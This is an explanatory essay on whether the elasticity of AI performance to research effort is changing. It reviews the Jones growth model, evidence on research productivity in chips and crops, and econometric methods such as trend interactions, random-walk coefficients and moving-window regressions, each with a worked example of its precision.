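# Is the elasticity of AI performance to research effort changing? Trend-interaction models and moving-window estimates

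## What the elasticity measures, and what a change in it would mean

The elasticity of AI performance to research effort is the percentage by which the performance of AI systems rises when research effort rises by one percent and all other inputs stay the same. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the standard definition of an elasticity in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and note that it equals the slope, at any point, of a graph of output against input on logarithmic axes.

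Suppose a laboratory with 100 researchers builds an AI system that can finish 60-minute programming tasks, and that with 110 researchers it would have built one that can finish 63-minute tasks. Effort is 10 percent higher and performance 5 percent higher, so the elasticity is about 0.5. If the elasticity is 0.5 at every scale, quadrupling the number of researchers doubles performance, and quadrupling it again doubles performance again. If the second quadrupling raises performance by only 50 percent, the elasticity over that stretch has dropped to about 0.3. Determining whether the elasticity has risen or fallen over the decades covered by AI test records is harder than it looks.

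### Effort, technology level and benchmark

Research effort (R from here on) is the quantity of research input in a period. One can count researchers, authors of papers or tests run, or one can start from spending. Spending needs a correction, because a dollar buys less of a scientist's time than it used to. The usual correction is to divide research spending by the wage of skilled workers, which gives an "effective number of researchers". Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, works through an example: an industry that spends $20 million when scientists earn $20,000, and $80 million when they earn $80,000, has 1,000 effective researchers both times. (The real headcount is lower, since some of the money buys equipment.)

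The technology level (A) measures how good the methods are, separate from how much hardware is used. For AI, it is usually defined as the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple version based on the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on its own measure of text prediction. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A, measured this way, rose 700-fold.

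A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, and the state of the art is the best score achieved on it by a given date. Benchmark scores and the technology level, A, are related but different outputs. A score can rise because methods improved or because someone bought more chips, whereas A is meant to exclude the effect of additional chips. An elasticity can therefore be interpreted only if we know which output it refers to.

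The scale used to measure output also matters. In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods for measuring returns to research, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out that for some measure X of efficiency, it may be unclear whether to use X, its logarithm or its exponential as a proxy for A. They choose the version that should eventually grow exponentially when research effort does.

### The Jones law of motion

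Most work on this subject rests on an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Others have since applied it to single technologies. With R for research effort, it reads:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

θ only sets the scale. The other two parameters carry the economics.

λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, twice the effort raises the growth rate by only about 41 percent. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives two reasons for expecting a value below 1: researchers duplicate one another's work, and the most valuable research is hard to split into parts that can run in parallel. A value above 1 is conceivable if researchers make each other more productive.

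β (beta) describes how much harder progress gets as the technology improves. If β is 0.5, a fourfold rise in A halves the growth rate that a given amount of effort produces. If β is zero, a constant number of researchers can keep A growing at the same percentage rate forever. A negative β would mean that each advance makes the next one easier.

The two combine into a single number when growth is balanced, which means that A and R both grow at constant rates. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side has to be constant as well. But A is rising, which pushes the right side down by β times the growth rate of A, and R is rising, which pushes it up by λ times the growth rate of R. The two pushes must cancel:

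β × (growth rate of A) = λ × (growth rate of R)

Rearranged, this gives the returns to research effort, r:

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

r is the long-run elasticity of the technology level to research effort. If effort grows by 10 percent a year and r is 2, the technology level eventually grows by 20 percent a year. λ is the elasticity of technology's growth rate to research effort in the immediate term, before the rising technology level slows that growth.

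Steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β, not their separate values. A field with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 has the same r, 2, as a field with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so in balanced growth their records have the same slope. Also, the ratio of growth rates equals r only once growth has settled down. After a small disturbance, half of the gap between that ratio and r closes in about 0.69 / (λ × the growth rate of R) years, which is ten years if λ is 1 and effort grows 7 percent a year. In AI, this half-life is far shorter if the relevant input is the computation used in experiments. That computation has grown so fast that *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts the half-life at a matter of months.

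### Slower progress, lower research productivity, lower elasticity

People who worry that research is yielding less may mean that progress is slowing, that research productivity is falling, or that the elasticity is falling. These claims are easy to confuse, but any one of them can be true while another is false.

Research productivity is the growth rate of the technology level divided by research effort: percentage growth per researcher, roughly. It is not an elasticity, and it can fall every year while λ, β and r never move. Take a field where λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so that r is 2, and let the number of researchers double every five years. (Growth rates here are continuously compounded, as is usual in this literature.)

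| Year | Researchers | Technology level | Growth of technology level per year | Growth per 100 researchers, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 28% | 28 |
| 5 | 200 | 4 | 28% | 14 |
| 10 | 400 | 16 | 28% | 7 |
| 15 | 800 | 64 | 28% | 3.5 |

Research productivity has fallen by a factor of eight, but progress has not slowed. The elasticity has not changed either, because the same three parameters generated every row. Under balanced growth, research productivity falls at exactly the rate effort grows, whatever the value of r, so a steep fall may show only that the field has been hiring quickly.

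If hiring stops in year 15, the 800 researchers keep raising A, but each further gain is harder. After a little over seven years, the growth rate has halved to 14 percent, even though the elasticity has not changed.

A falling elasticity is a change in the parameters themselves. If β rose from 0.5 to 1, r would fall from 2 to 1, and a field that still doubled its researchers every five years would eventually see its technology level grow by 14 percent a year instead of 28. But if the field also doubled the growth rate of its researchers, the change could not be detected from the pace of progress alone. Clancy similarly argues that a decline in research productivity does not have to slow technology down, because society has been putting in more effort to compensate.

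### Computer chips as the model case

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the study that made this subject famous, compared research effort with progress across a range of firms and industries, including chips, crops and medicine. Its best-known result concerns Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

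In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues measure research output by the growth of chip density, which they take to be a steady 35 percent a year since 1971. They measure research effort by adding up the research budgets of some 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and dividing the total by the wage of skilled workers. Effort rose 18-fold by 2014, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year. The factor is 8 with their narrowest industry-wide count of research budgets and 26 with a broad one.

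They set λ to 1 throughout, partly because dividing by wages already gives less weight to less talented recruits. Then β is 6.8 divided by 35, or about 0.2, and r is about 5. (The value of r survives a different choice of λ. With λ at 0.75, β comes out near 0.15 and the ratio is still about 5.)

An r of 5 is surprisingly high. Research productivity fell quickly in chips, yet chips show the mildest diminishing returns of all the cases for which the working paper reports a positive β. The last column below is calculated from the paper's values of β, with λ set to 1.

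| Case | Change in research productivity per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | about 5 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | about 0.3 |
| Corn yields, seed research only, 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | about 0.14 |
| Wheat yields, with crop protection research, 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 3.7 | about 0.27 |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection research, 1969–2009 | +1.3% | −0.9 | not defined |

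Chips have by far the best r of these fields, even though they had one of the steepest falls in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues explain that research productivity fell so fast in chips because research effort grew rapidly, probably due to demand for better chips from so many other industries.

Wheat is an exception too. According to *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, cotton and wheat both had long periods in which research effort stayed about level and yields kept growing at a constant rate. Research productivity for cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then fell steeply. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, that had fallen to just over one year.

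These exceptions matter more than the headline result for the question of whether the elasticity is changing. β was near zero or negative in the good stretches and positive afterwards, so no constant β fits the whole record. Comparing only the first and last years averages over such a change. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the method because one can always make the Jones law match the data by choosing a new β for each period and sector, although the equation has only one.

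### The dispute over "harder"

Critics of Bloom and colleagues mostly accept the numbers but object to how they are described. Clancy gives the example of corn. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Because yields climbed from about 100 bushels towards 150, annual growth fell from 1.5 percent to 1 percent. Yet the same effort added the same amount every year, so it is questionable to say that corn became harder to improve. What's New Under the Sun gives a simpler example, in which cooks invent one recipe a year. Growth is 10 percent when they have ten recipes and 1 percent when they have a hundred, but nobody would conclude that the cooks had got worse. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short note on the working paper, questions why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

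The newsletter gives two replies. The first comes from growth theory. The models that Bloom and colleagues set out to test assume that a fixed bundle of research resources yields a fixed number of innovations. But as the economy grows, one researcher's wage buys a better bundle, with faster computers and a larger stock of knowledge, so a constant effective number of researchers should produce constant percentage growth, and it has not. The second reply is that people are used to computers doubling in power every few years, and keeping that up takes more and more work, whatever we call it.

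Much of this disagreement is about which values of β count as "harder", and the choice doesn't affect β or r. When β equals 1, constant effort produces constant absolute gains. The critics want to reserve "harder" for values above 1, while Bloom and colleagues use it for any value above zero. On the working paper's figures, the US economy and corn are getting harder to improve by both definitions. (Clancy warns that the real calculations are less simple than the corn example, and the working paper, which covers a longer period and counts effort differently, has corn research growing severalfold.) Chips are getting harder to improve only by Bloom and colleagues' definition, because at a β of 0.2 a constant research force would have added more transistors each year than the year before.

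A more serious objection is that the measurements track only chip density, while chip research also has other goals, such as saving energy. Researchers may have been as productive as ever, but partly in ways that weren't measured. What's New Under the Sun calculates that this could explain the whole decline in measured productivity only if the share of research aimed at density had fallen from 100 percent in 1970 to about 5 percent in 2015. That seems far too large a fall, though a smaller shift could well account for part of the decline.

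Fort and colleagues present the most serious current challenge. They linked the patents of US firms to census records from 1977 to 2021 and separately examined how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. Growth per unit of research fell, as Bloom and colleagues found, but the elasticity of patents to research spending within firms rose from 0.26 in the earliest years to 0.48 in the period ending in 2016. Research productivity and an elasticity therefore moved in opposite directions, although the output was growth for the first and patents for the second. The estimates are not causal, and they acknowledge that patents are only a subset of ideas.

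An essay in the magazine Asterisk concludes that markets are at fault, and gives the hypothetical example of seeds that keep improving but that farmers never buy. Yields would stall even though the research had succeeded. AI benchmarks have other weaknesses, but they are less exposed to this objection because a model's score does not depend on whether anyone buys the model.

### Why forecasters care

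The value of r matters most if AI systems do all the research on AI methods while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Doubling the efficiency of the methods then doubles the research work the same chips can do, so R grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for R in the Jones law makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, every advance raises the growth rate and progress accelerates without further outside input. If r is below 1, every advance lowers the growth rate and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general version of this condition, which is that the strengths of all the feedback loops add up to more than one.

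The scenario is highly idealised. Research also needs computation for experiments, and if that limits progress, extra AI researchers add less and the threshold becomes too high to reach. Still, the scenario explains why people have estimated r for chess programs and frontier laboratories, and why a drift from 1.2 to 0.9 would matter far more than one from 5 to 4.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the elasticities need not be constant, so acceleration at one time does not guarantee acceleration later. Most models still hold them fixed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the standard treatment of diminishing returns as scale-free, so diminishing returns alone can never stop A from rising. If there is a limit to how good methods can get, β must rise and r must fall as A approaches it.

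Ordinary forecasts that don't involve automation also rely on a constant r. Whitfill and colleagues predict the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. In their model, the growth rate of that length is proportional to (1 + r) times the growth rate of computation. They don't need a value for r, because they estimate the whole multiplier from 2018 to 2025 data and assume it stays the same. Using that multiplier and OpenAI's projections of its own spending on computation, they expect AI systems to complete month-long tasks half of the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. If r was 2 over the 2018 to 2025 period and then fell to 1, 1 + r would fall from 3 to 2, and task length would grow a third more slowly than they predict, even if computation grew as projected.

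## Models in which the elasticity changes with time

Holding the elasticity constant amounts to fitting one straight line through the logarithms of performance and research effort:

ln A = a + b ln R + error

Here ln is the natural logarithm and b is the elasticity. (If growth is close to balanced, b is an estimate of r.) The standard way to relax this is to add an interaction, which is the product of two variables, in this case time and effort:

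ln A = a + b ln R + c (t × ln R) + error

The two terms containing ln R add up to (b + ct) × ln R, so the elasticity in year t is b + ct. It can rise or fall over time, but only by the same amount, c, each year.

The coefficients are easiest to interpret if t counts years from the middle of the sample and R is effort divided by its level in the middle year, so that ln R is zero in that year. Then a is the log of performance in that year, b is the elasticity in that year, and c is the yearly change in the elasticity.

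Suppose a record from 1985 to 2025 gives b = 0.8 (standard error 0.05) and c = −0.01 (standard error 0.006). The fitted elasticity is then 1.0 in 1985, 0.8 in 2005 and 0.6 in 2025.

### Why time and effort are centred

Centring time changes the meaning of b but not the estimated drift, c. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, shows that subtracting a constant from a variable leaves the interaction coefficient and its standard error unchanged. If t were the calendar year, c would still be −0.01, but b would be the elasticity in the year 0, which is 20.85 on the same fitted line, with a standard error of 12.

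Centring effort matters more, because here it changes the answer. The textbook result assumes that both variables also appear on their own, but the equation above has no separate term in t. Suppose effort grows 7 percent a year from 1,000 researchers in 2005. Using the plain headcount for R would raise the estimate of b from 0.8 to about 1.8, although the data and the fit would be the same. This is because the equation allows no change in performance over time at the level of effort where ln R is zero, which is a single researcher if R is a plain headcount. Dividing by the 2005 level is more sensible, but still a convention. The proper fix is to add a separate term in t, but that causes a different problem, discussed below.

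### Many benchmarks at once

Long records usually combine benchmarks whose scores are in different units. The usual solution is to give each benchmark i its own constant, known as a fixed effect:

ln A(i, t) = a(i) + b ln R(t) + c (t × ln R(t)) + error

The constants absorb differences in level between benchmarks, such as between a chess rating and an image classification score, so b and c describe changes within each benchmark. Whitfill and colleagues use constants of this kind in their work on task length, and note that subtracting each group's average from both variables and then fitting a single slope is equivalent. With an interaction, one has to compute the product t × ln R first and then subtract its group average, because multiplying the two adjusted variables together gives a different variable.

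Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, give separate constants to six measures of AI output, including papers, patents, chess ratings and an index built from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset. They assume the elasticities rather than estimating them, using 0.2 for computing equipment and 0.8 for researchers, based on the share of research organisations' value added that goes to payroll. They keep the model this simple partly because several decades of yearly figures, each closely related to the one before, make a small sample. If such data are barely enough to estimate one fixed elasticity, they are even less adequate for estimating how it changes over time.

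Adding benchmarks helps only to a limited extent. If every benchmark is paired with the same series for total research effort, fifty benchmarks over forty years still contain only forty values of effort. A good year for AI also raises many scores at once, so the standard errors have to account for errors that are correlated across benchmarks within a year.

### The confidence band

The variance of the fitted elasticity follows from the ordinary rule for the variance of a sum:

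Var(b + ct) = Var(b) + t² Var(c) + 2t Cov(b, c)

The standard error is the square root of this, and the 95 percent band is the fitted elasticity plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The term t² Var(c) grows in both directions from the middle of the sample, because an error in the drift adds up over the years. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the band is narrowest at t = −Cov(b, c)/Var(c). If the covariance is zero, that is the middle year. (Centring brings the covariance close to zero when effort grows steadily.)

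In the example, with zero covariance, the standard error in both 1985 and 2025 is √(0.05² + 20² × 0.006²), or 0.13.

| Year | t | Fitted elasticity | Standard error | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | −20 | 1.0 | 0.13 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| 1995 | −10 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.75 to 1.05 |
| 2005 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 2015 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.55 to 0.85 |
| 2025 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
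| 2035 (extrapolated) | 30 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.87 |

Forecasters mostly want the current elasticity, but estimates are more than twice as uncertain at the end of the sample as in the middle.

In this example, the fitted elasticity falls by 0.4 over forty years, with a standard error of 40 × 0.006 = 0.24. The ratio of the fall to its standard error is 1.67, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. The 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 0.87 to a rise of 0.07. I would call this weak evidence of a fall, possibly a large one, and certainly not evidence that the elasticity is constant.

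These estimates do not show that the elasticity has fallen below 1, the threshold at which self-improving AI research would accelerate, since 1985, even though the 1985 band includes 1 and the 2025 band lies entirely below it. *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (Liu, Liu and Xu, 2025) shows that comparing any two points on the line is the same as testing whether c is zero, and here c is not significant. The elasticity in 2025 is below 1 on these numbers, but it may have been below 1 in 1985 too.

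The Johnson–Neyman technique, which the software package described in *int3ract* (2026) implements, finds the range over which a slope differs significantly from zero. If we adapt it to a threshold of 1, we find that the elasticity is significantly below 1 from 1998 onwards. This date need not mark any event, because it is only the year in which the upper edge of the confidence band drops below 1.

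The band is pointwise, so it has 95 percent coverage for any single year but less for the whole path. Replacing 1.96 with 2.45 gives 95 percent coverage for the whole straight line and widens the 2025 band from ±0.25 to ±0.32. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent from year to year. If each year's error has a correlation of 0.8 with the previous year's, the true standard errors can be up to three times as large as those calculated.

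### When effort grows exponentially

There is a more basic problem, which would remain even if the errors were tiny. Suppose effort grows at a constant rate g. Then ln R = gt, a straight line in time, and t × ln R = gt², a quadratic. The regression becomes:

ln A = a + (bg) t + (cg) t² + error

This is just a curve fitted to performance over time. The only thing the effort data contribute is g, the number we divide the coefficients by. The estimated elasticity therefore rises if the log of performance curves upwards and falls if it curves downwards, whatever causes the curvature.

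For instance, if effort grows 7 percent a year while performance growth slows steadily from 8.4 percent a year in 1985 to 2.8 percent in 2025, the fitted line falls from 1.0 to 0.6, exactly as in the example. A falling elasticity could explain the slowdown, but so could slower growth in computation or a benchmark on which scores are nearing the maximum.

If we fit yearly changes instead of levels, the same record gives a different drift. Performance grew 1.2 times as fast as effort in 1985 and 0.4 times as fast in 2025, so regressing performance growth on effort growth gives an elasticity that falls from 1.2 to 0.4, twice as steep a fall as in the levels regression. The estimates differ because the levels regression applies the 2025 elasticity to all the effort added since 2005, not just to the latest year's increase. Since r is a ratio of growth rates, the regression on yearly changes is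 closer to what forecasters need.

A natural response is to add a separate time trend, d × t, for progress that would have happened without any extra effort. But if ln R = gt, then b ln R and d × t are both proportional to t, so the data can't separate b from d. In the example, b = 0.8 with no trend fits exactly as well as b = 0 with a trend of 5.6 percent a year. c can still be estimated, but only from the curvature, and adding a quadratic trend would make that impossible too.

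In practice, research effort never grows at a perfectly constant rate, so the software does return an estimate, but a very imprecise one. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a correlation of ρ between two explanatory variables shrinks the effective sample size for separating their effects by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). In their US economy example, the logs of productivity and research effort have a correlation of 0.974, so about 67 yearly observations are only as informative as about 3. The same formula applies to effort and time. With a correlation of 0.99, forty years of data are equivalent to less than one independent observation, and with 0.9 they are equivalent to seven or eight.

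When Erdil and colleagues fit the Jones law to the US data, they estimate λ at 1.33 with a standard error of about 0.8, and β at 5.4 with a standard error of 2.5. Both estimates are too imprecise to be much use, but the ratio r = λ/β is better determined, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, provided λ is positive. So even a convincing drift in r over the years might not show whether λ or β had changed.

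Liu and colleagues explain that estimating how an effect varies with some factor requires enough observations near each value of that factor, and enough variation in the cause among those observations. A single yearly record does not meet this condition, because the factor is the year and each year has only one level of effort. The estimate for 2025 therefore depends on the straight line that we imposed.

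### What kind of data would help

The effects of research effort and time are easier to separate when effort departs from its trend, as it does if funding collapses and researchers leave. AI has had such periods, the "AI winters", which Douglas and Verstyuk date to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000. They report that neither stands out as unusual in their framework, but their data before 2000 come at ten-year intervals, so a six-year slump could fall between two observations. Using the winters this way would require yearly counts of researchers and some allowance for the delay between hiring people and getting results.

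Differences between fields are more promising. If effort grew much faster in one field than in another during the same year, one can include a separate constant for each year to absorb anything that affects all fields equally. Comparing fields still identifies the elasticity.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) estimates elasticities for computer-vision research with respect to capital and human capital, using a model that includes a time trend. For image classification, the elasticity to human capital is 0.21 with 6-month periods, 0.35 with 12-month periods and 0.18 with 18-month periods, with standard errors of around 0.1. Pooling the computer-vision data gives steadier values of 0.27, 0.26 and 0.21, with standard errors of about 0.07. With standard errors of this size, a drift of 0.1 per decade, as in the worked example, would be very hard to detect.

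With enough separate firms or fields, one could estimate a new elasticity each year instead of assuming a linear trend. *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Production Functions Invariant to Productivity Dynamics* (2026) does this for several manufacturing industries. In bread making, the estimated elasticity of output to materials is 0.68 in 2005, zero in 2006 and 0.68 again in 2007. It is zero in six of the eighteen years from 2003 to 2020. The paper treats years whose confidence intervals don't overlap as evidence of real change, but that standard seems too lenient here, because bakers presumably needed flour even in the years when the estimate is zero. Single-year estimates are too noisy, so some pooling across years is necessary.

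### Periods instead of a straight line

One way to pool is to divide the record into a few periods. A period dummy is a variable equal to 1 during a given period and 0 otherwise. Multiplying each dummy by ln R gives every period its own elasticity, so the elasticity no longer has to follow a straight line over time. This assumes that the elasticity changes only at the boundaries between periods. The analyst has to choose those boundaries before looking at the results. Otherwise the usual significance levels are wrong, and the analyst needs a break test designed for unknown dates.

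Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, run such a regression on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their input is training computation, not research effort, and their output is the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The slope is therefore not strictly an elasticity, but the same method can be applied directly to research effort. The regression includes constants for each period and each group of developers.

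| Period | Change in log-odds per tenfold increase in computation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to September 2023 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| October 2023 to June 2024 | 0.13 higher | 0.17 |
| July 2024 to March 2025 | 0.16 higher | 0.19 |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a meaningful shift. They are right, but the test is weak because the 95 percent interval for the change between the first and last periods is wide, from −0.22 to +0.54. With a starting slope of 0.64, that is consistent with anything from a fall of a third to a rise of more than 80 percent.

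This is despite unusually good data. Models at the 95th percentile of computation used 1,321 times as much as models at the 5th, so the data still contain information about the slope after a constant is included for each period. They would not if each period had only one level of input. Records of research effort rarely contain such large differences.

### An elasticity that follows a random walk

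The other common approach is to let the elasticity move a little every year. It can't move freely. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Quantitative methods in finance*, a set of lecture notes, explains that a regression with new coefficients for every observation fits perfectly and is worthless, because every random error becomes a change in the coefficients. Some restriction is needed, and the usual one is a random walk:

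ln A(t) = a + b(t) ln R(t) + error

b(t) = b(t−1) + u(t)

Each year's elasticity is last year's plus a random step, u. This adds the assumption that changes are frequent, small and equally likely to go up or down. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the steps divided by the variance of the errors, determines how much the estimated elasticity can vary over time. The elasticity is constant if the ratio is zero, and the estimate follows every fluctuation in the data if the ratio is very large.

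The Kalman filter, an algorithm for tracking a quantity that one cannot observe directly, estimates the path one year at a time:

1. Carry last year's elasticity forward and add the variance of one step to its uncertainty. Say the estimate was 0.8 with a standard error of 0.1 and a typical step is 0.05. The variance rises from 0.01 to 0.0125.
2. Predict this year's performance and compare it with the actual figure. Suppose ln R is 1, the intercept is known, and the log of performance comes in 0.3 below the prediction.
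3. Decide how much of the miss to blame on the elasticity. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, and so a variance of 0.04, the share is 0.0125/(0.0125 + 0.04), or about 24 percent.
4. Revise the elasticity by 24 percent of −0.3, from 0.80 to 0.73, and go on to the next year.

The Kalman filter estimates each year's elasticity using only data up to that year. A second pass, the Kalman smoother, runs backwards so that each estimate also draws on later data. The smoother is therefore better for describing history, while the filter shows what one could have known at the time. *Time-Varying Parameters as Ridge Regressions* (2020) shows that one can also estimate this kind of path without a filter, by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty on the squared changes in the coefficients from one period to the next. A larger penalty makes the estimated coefficients change less over time.

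This works well with plenty of data. Vansteenberghe simulates 500 quarters of an economy in which the true effect of economic slack on inflation falls smoothly from 0.45 to 0.15. A constant-coefficient regression gives 0.33, more than twice the true value at the end. The penalised path has a typical error of 0.05, compared with 0.13 for the constant estimate. But following the change took about 14 effective parameters in that family of models, and a forty-year record of AI performance has less than a tenth as many observations as the simulation.

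The main difficulty with short records is estimating the size of the steps. Maximum likelihood, the usual method, often gives an estimate of exactly zero when the true size is small but positive. *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate* (Buncic, 2020) reviews simulations of a slowly drifting average with 500 observations. When the typical step was 0.2 percent as large as the typical error, one version of maximum likelihood found no drift in 91 percent of samples, and a better version found none in 60 percent. The problem had almost disappeared once steps reached 4 percent of the error. Its severity depends roughly on this percentage multiplied by the number of observations, so with forty yearly observations the steps would have to be about half as large as the errors to avoid it to the same degree. A finding of no drift in a short AI record would therefore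 be weak evidence that the elasticity is constant.

A model can also show drift where there is none. An influential model of the natural rate of interest contains a component that follows a random walk and appears to have declined strongly. Buncic traces the decline to an error in the procedure used to estimate the size of the steps. Correcting the error cuts the typical step from 0.15 to 0.004. When he applied the original procedure to simulated data with no drift, it could produce a larger step size than it had for the real data in 46 percent of samples.

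A random walk also describes sudden change poorly. If a new method changed the elasticity abruptly, the smoother would spread the jump over many years. In a simulation with an abrupt break, Vansteenberghe finds that the smoothed path starts to move before the break because it uses later data. Changes in the size of the errors can also look like drift in the elasticity if the model treats the error variance as constant.

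Letting the elasticity vary more flexibly does not solve the problem of exponential effort. If ln R is linear in time, an elasticity that drifts over time can pick up any slow influence on performance, just as the linear trend interaction picks up any curvature.

### An elasticity that depends on scale

The elasticity might depend on the size of the inputs rather than on the date. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining methods have improved faster at the scale of frontier models than at small scale, contrary to the usual assumption that improvements help equally at every scale. In that case, a regression with a time interaction could show the elasticity changing over time simply because models grew.

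Whitfill and colleagues try a version of this for the elasticity of task length to training computation, holding methods fixed. They replace the logarithm of computation, X, with a more flexible curve, (X^ρ − 1)/ρ, which becomes the logarithm as ρ approaches zero. When ρ is negative, the elasticity falls as X grows. Their estimate of ρ is negative, though they describe the evidence for a decline as weak. In their forecast, the expected slowdown in computation delays AI systems that can complete week-long tasks by two years if the elasticity is constant and by seven if it declines.

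## Moving-window estimates and their confidence bands

A moving window lets the elasticity change over time without assuming a shape for the change. It treats the elasticity as constant for a fixed number of years, n, and then estimates it again on a slightly later stretch of the record. For a record from 1986 to 2025 and a window of ten years, the procedure is:

1. Regress ln A on ln R, with a constant, using only the years 1986 to 1995. Keep the slope and its standard error.
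2. Drop 1986, add 1996, and run the regression again.
3. Continue one year at a time until the window covers 2016 to 2025. Forty years hold 31 such windows.
4. Plot the 31 slopes, each with its 95 percent interval, against the middle year or the last year of the window.

Brown, Durbin and Evans described moving regressions in a 1975 paper on whether regression relationships are stable over time. It also covers coefficients that are polynomials in time, of which the trend interaction is the simplest case. The three statisticians emphasised graphs, and most people still use moving regressions graphically.

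The main advantage of moving windows over a trend interaction is that they allow the elasticity to rise, fall and rise again. Each window also has its own constant, so measuring R in single researchers or in thousands doesn't change the estimated elasticity, whereas it did change the results of the trend interaction. When effort grows steadily, the slope is an average ratio of performance growth to effort growth within the window, which is close to what forecasters need.

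That average makes a sudden change look gradual. A ten-year window contains nine yearly increases, and with steady effort growth the regression gives the middle increase a weight of 15 percent and the first and last about 5 percent each. If the elasticity changed abruptly in 2012, the plot would spread the change over most of a decade, because every window ending between 2013 and 2020 would mix old and new values. The new value would first get more than half the weight in the window ending in 2017.

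### How precise one window is

The standard error of a regression slope is the standard deviation of the errors, s, divided by the square root of the sum of squared deviations of the explanatory variable from its mean. If effort grows steadily at rate g, then ln R = gt, and the sum is g² times the sum of squared deviations of the years. For n consecutive years, that second sum is n(n² − 1)/12. (For five years the deviations are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, whose squares add up to 10, and 5 × 24/12 is also 10.) This gives:

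standard error = (s/g) × √(12/(n(n² − 1)))

Suppose performance typically lies about 20 percent above or below its trend line (s = 0.2) and effort grows 10 percent a year (g = 0.1).

| Window | Rise in effort across the window | Standard error | t value | 95% interval | Windows in forty years | Separate windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 18-fold | 0.04 | 2.05 | ±0.09 | 11 | 1 |
| 20 years | 6.7-fold | 0.08 | 2.10 | ±0.16 | 21 | 2 |
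| 10 years | 2.5-fold | 0.22 | 2.31 | ±0.51 | 31 | 4 |
| 5 years | 1.5-fold | 0.63 | 3.18 | ±2.0 | 36 | 8 |

Shortening the window reduces precision sharply because it leaves fewer years and less variation in effort. Halving the window multiplies the standard error by about 2.8. The t value that replaces the usual 1.96 also rises, because the regression estimates the size of the noise from the same few points. A five-year window with an estimate of 0.8 has a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.8, which is too wide to be useful for almost any purpose.

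The standard error depends as much on the growth rate of effort as on the noise. If effort grew only 2 percent a year during some period, a ten-year window covering it would have a standard error of 1.1 instead of 0.22. Large swings in the plotted elasticity may therefore only reflect years when funding was flat.

Testing whether the elasticity changed requires comparing windows. The variances of the slopes from two separate ten-year windows add, so the difference between the slopes has a standard error of 0.22 × √2, or 0.31. With 16 degrees of freedom, the critical t value is 2.12. The slopes must therefore differ by about 0.66 for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level, so a fall from 1.0 to 0.4 would not be significant.

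A test's power is the probability that it detects a change of a given size. If the true elasticity fell by 0.4 between the two decades, the comparison would detect the fall only about 23 percent of the time. The change would have to be about 0.93 for power to reach 80 percent. Two twenty-year windows reach 80 percent power for a change of about 0.32, but they use the whole record for a single comparison.

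The trend interaction is more precise if its assumption holds. With the same noise and effort growth, and a performance growth rate that drifts in a straight line, its estimate of the change between the first and last decades has a standard error of 0.16, about half that of the two-window comparison.

### Errors that persist from year to year

These calculations, like the band around the trend interaction, assume independent errors. Errors in AI records are unlikely to be independent, because a method that gave unusually good results one year is still available the next, and a state-of-the-art score never falls. If each year's error has a correlation of ρ with the previous year's, the true standard error in a long window is √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) times the one the formula gives. At a correlation of 0.6, it is twice as large.

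In a ten-year window, the same correlation raises the true standard error from 0.22 to about 0.32. The fitted line also shifts towards any run of good or bad years, so the residuals are smaller than the true errors. The regression would typically give a standard error of about 0.17, little more than half the true one.

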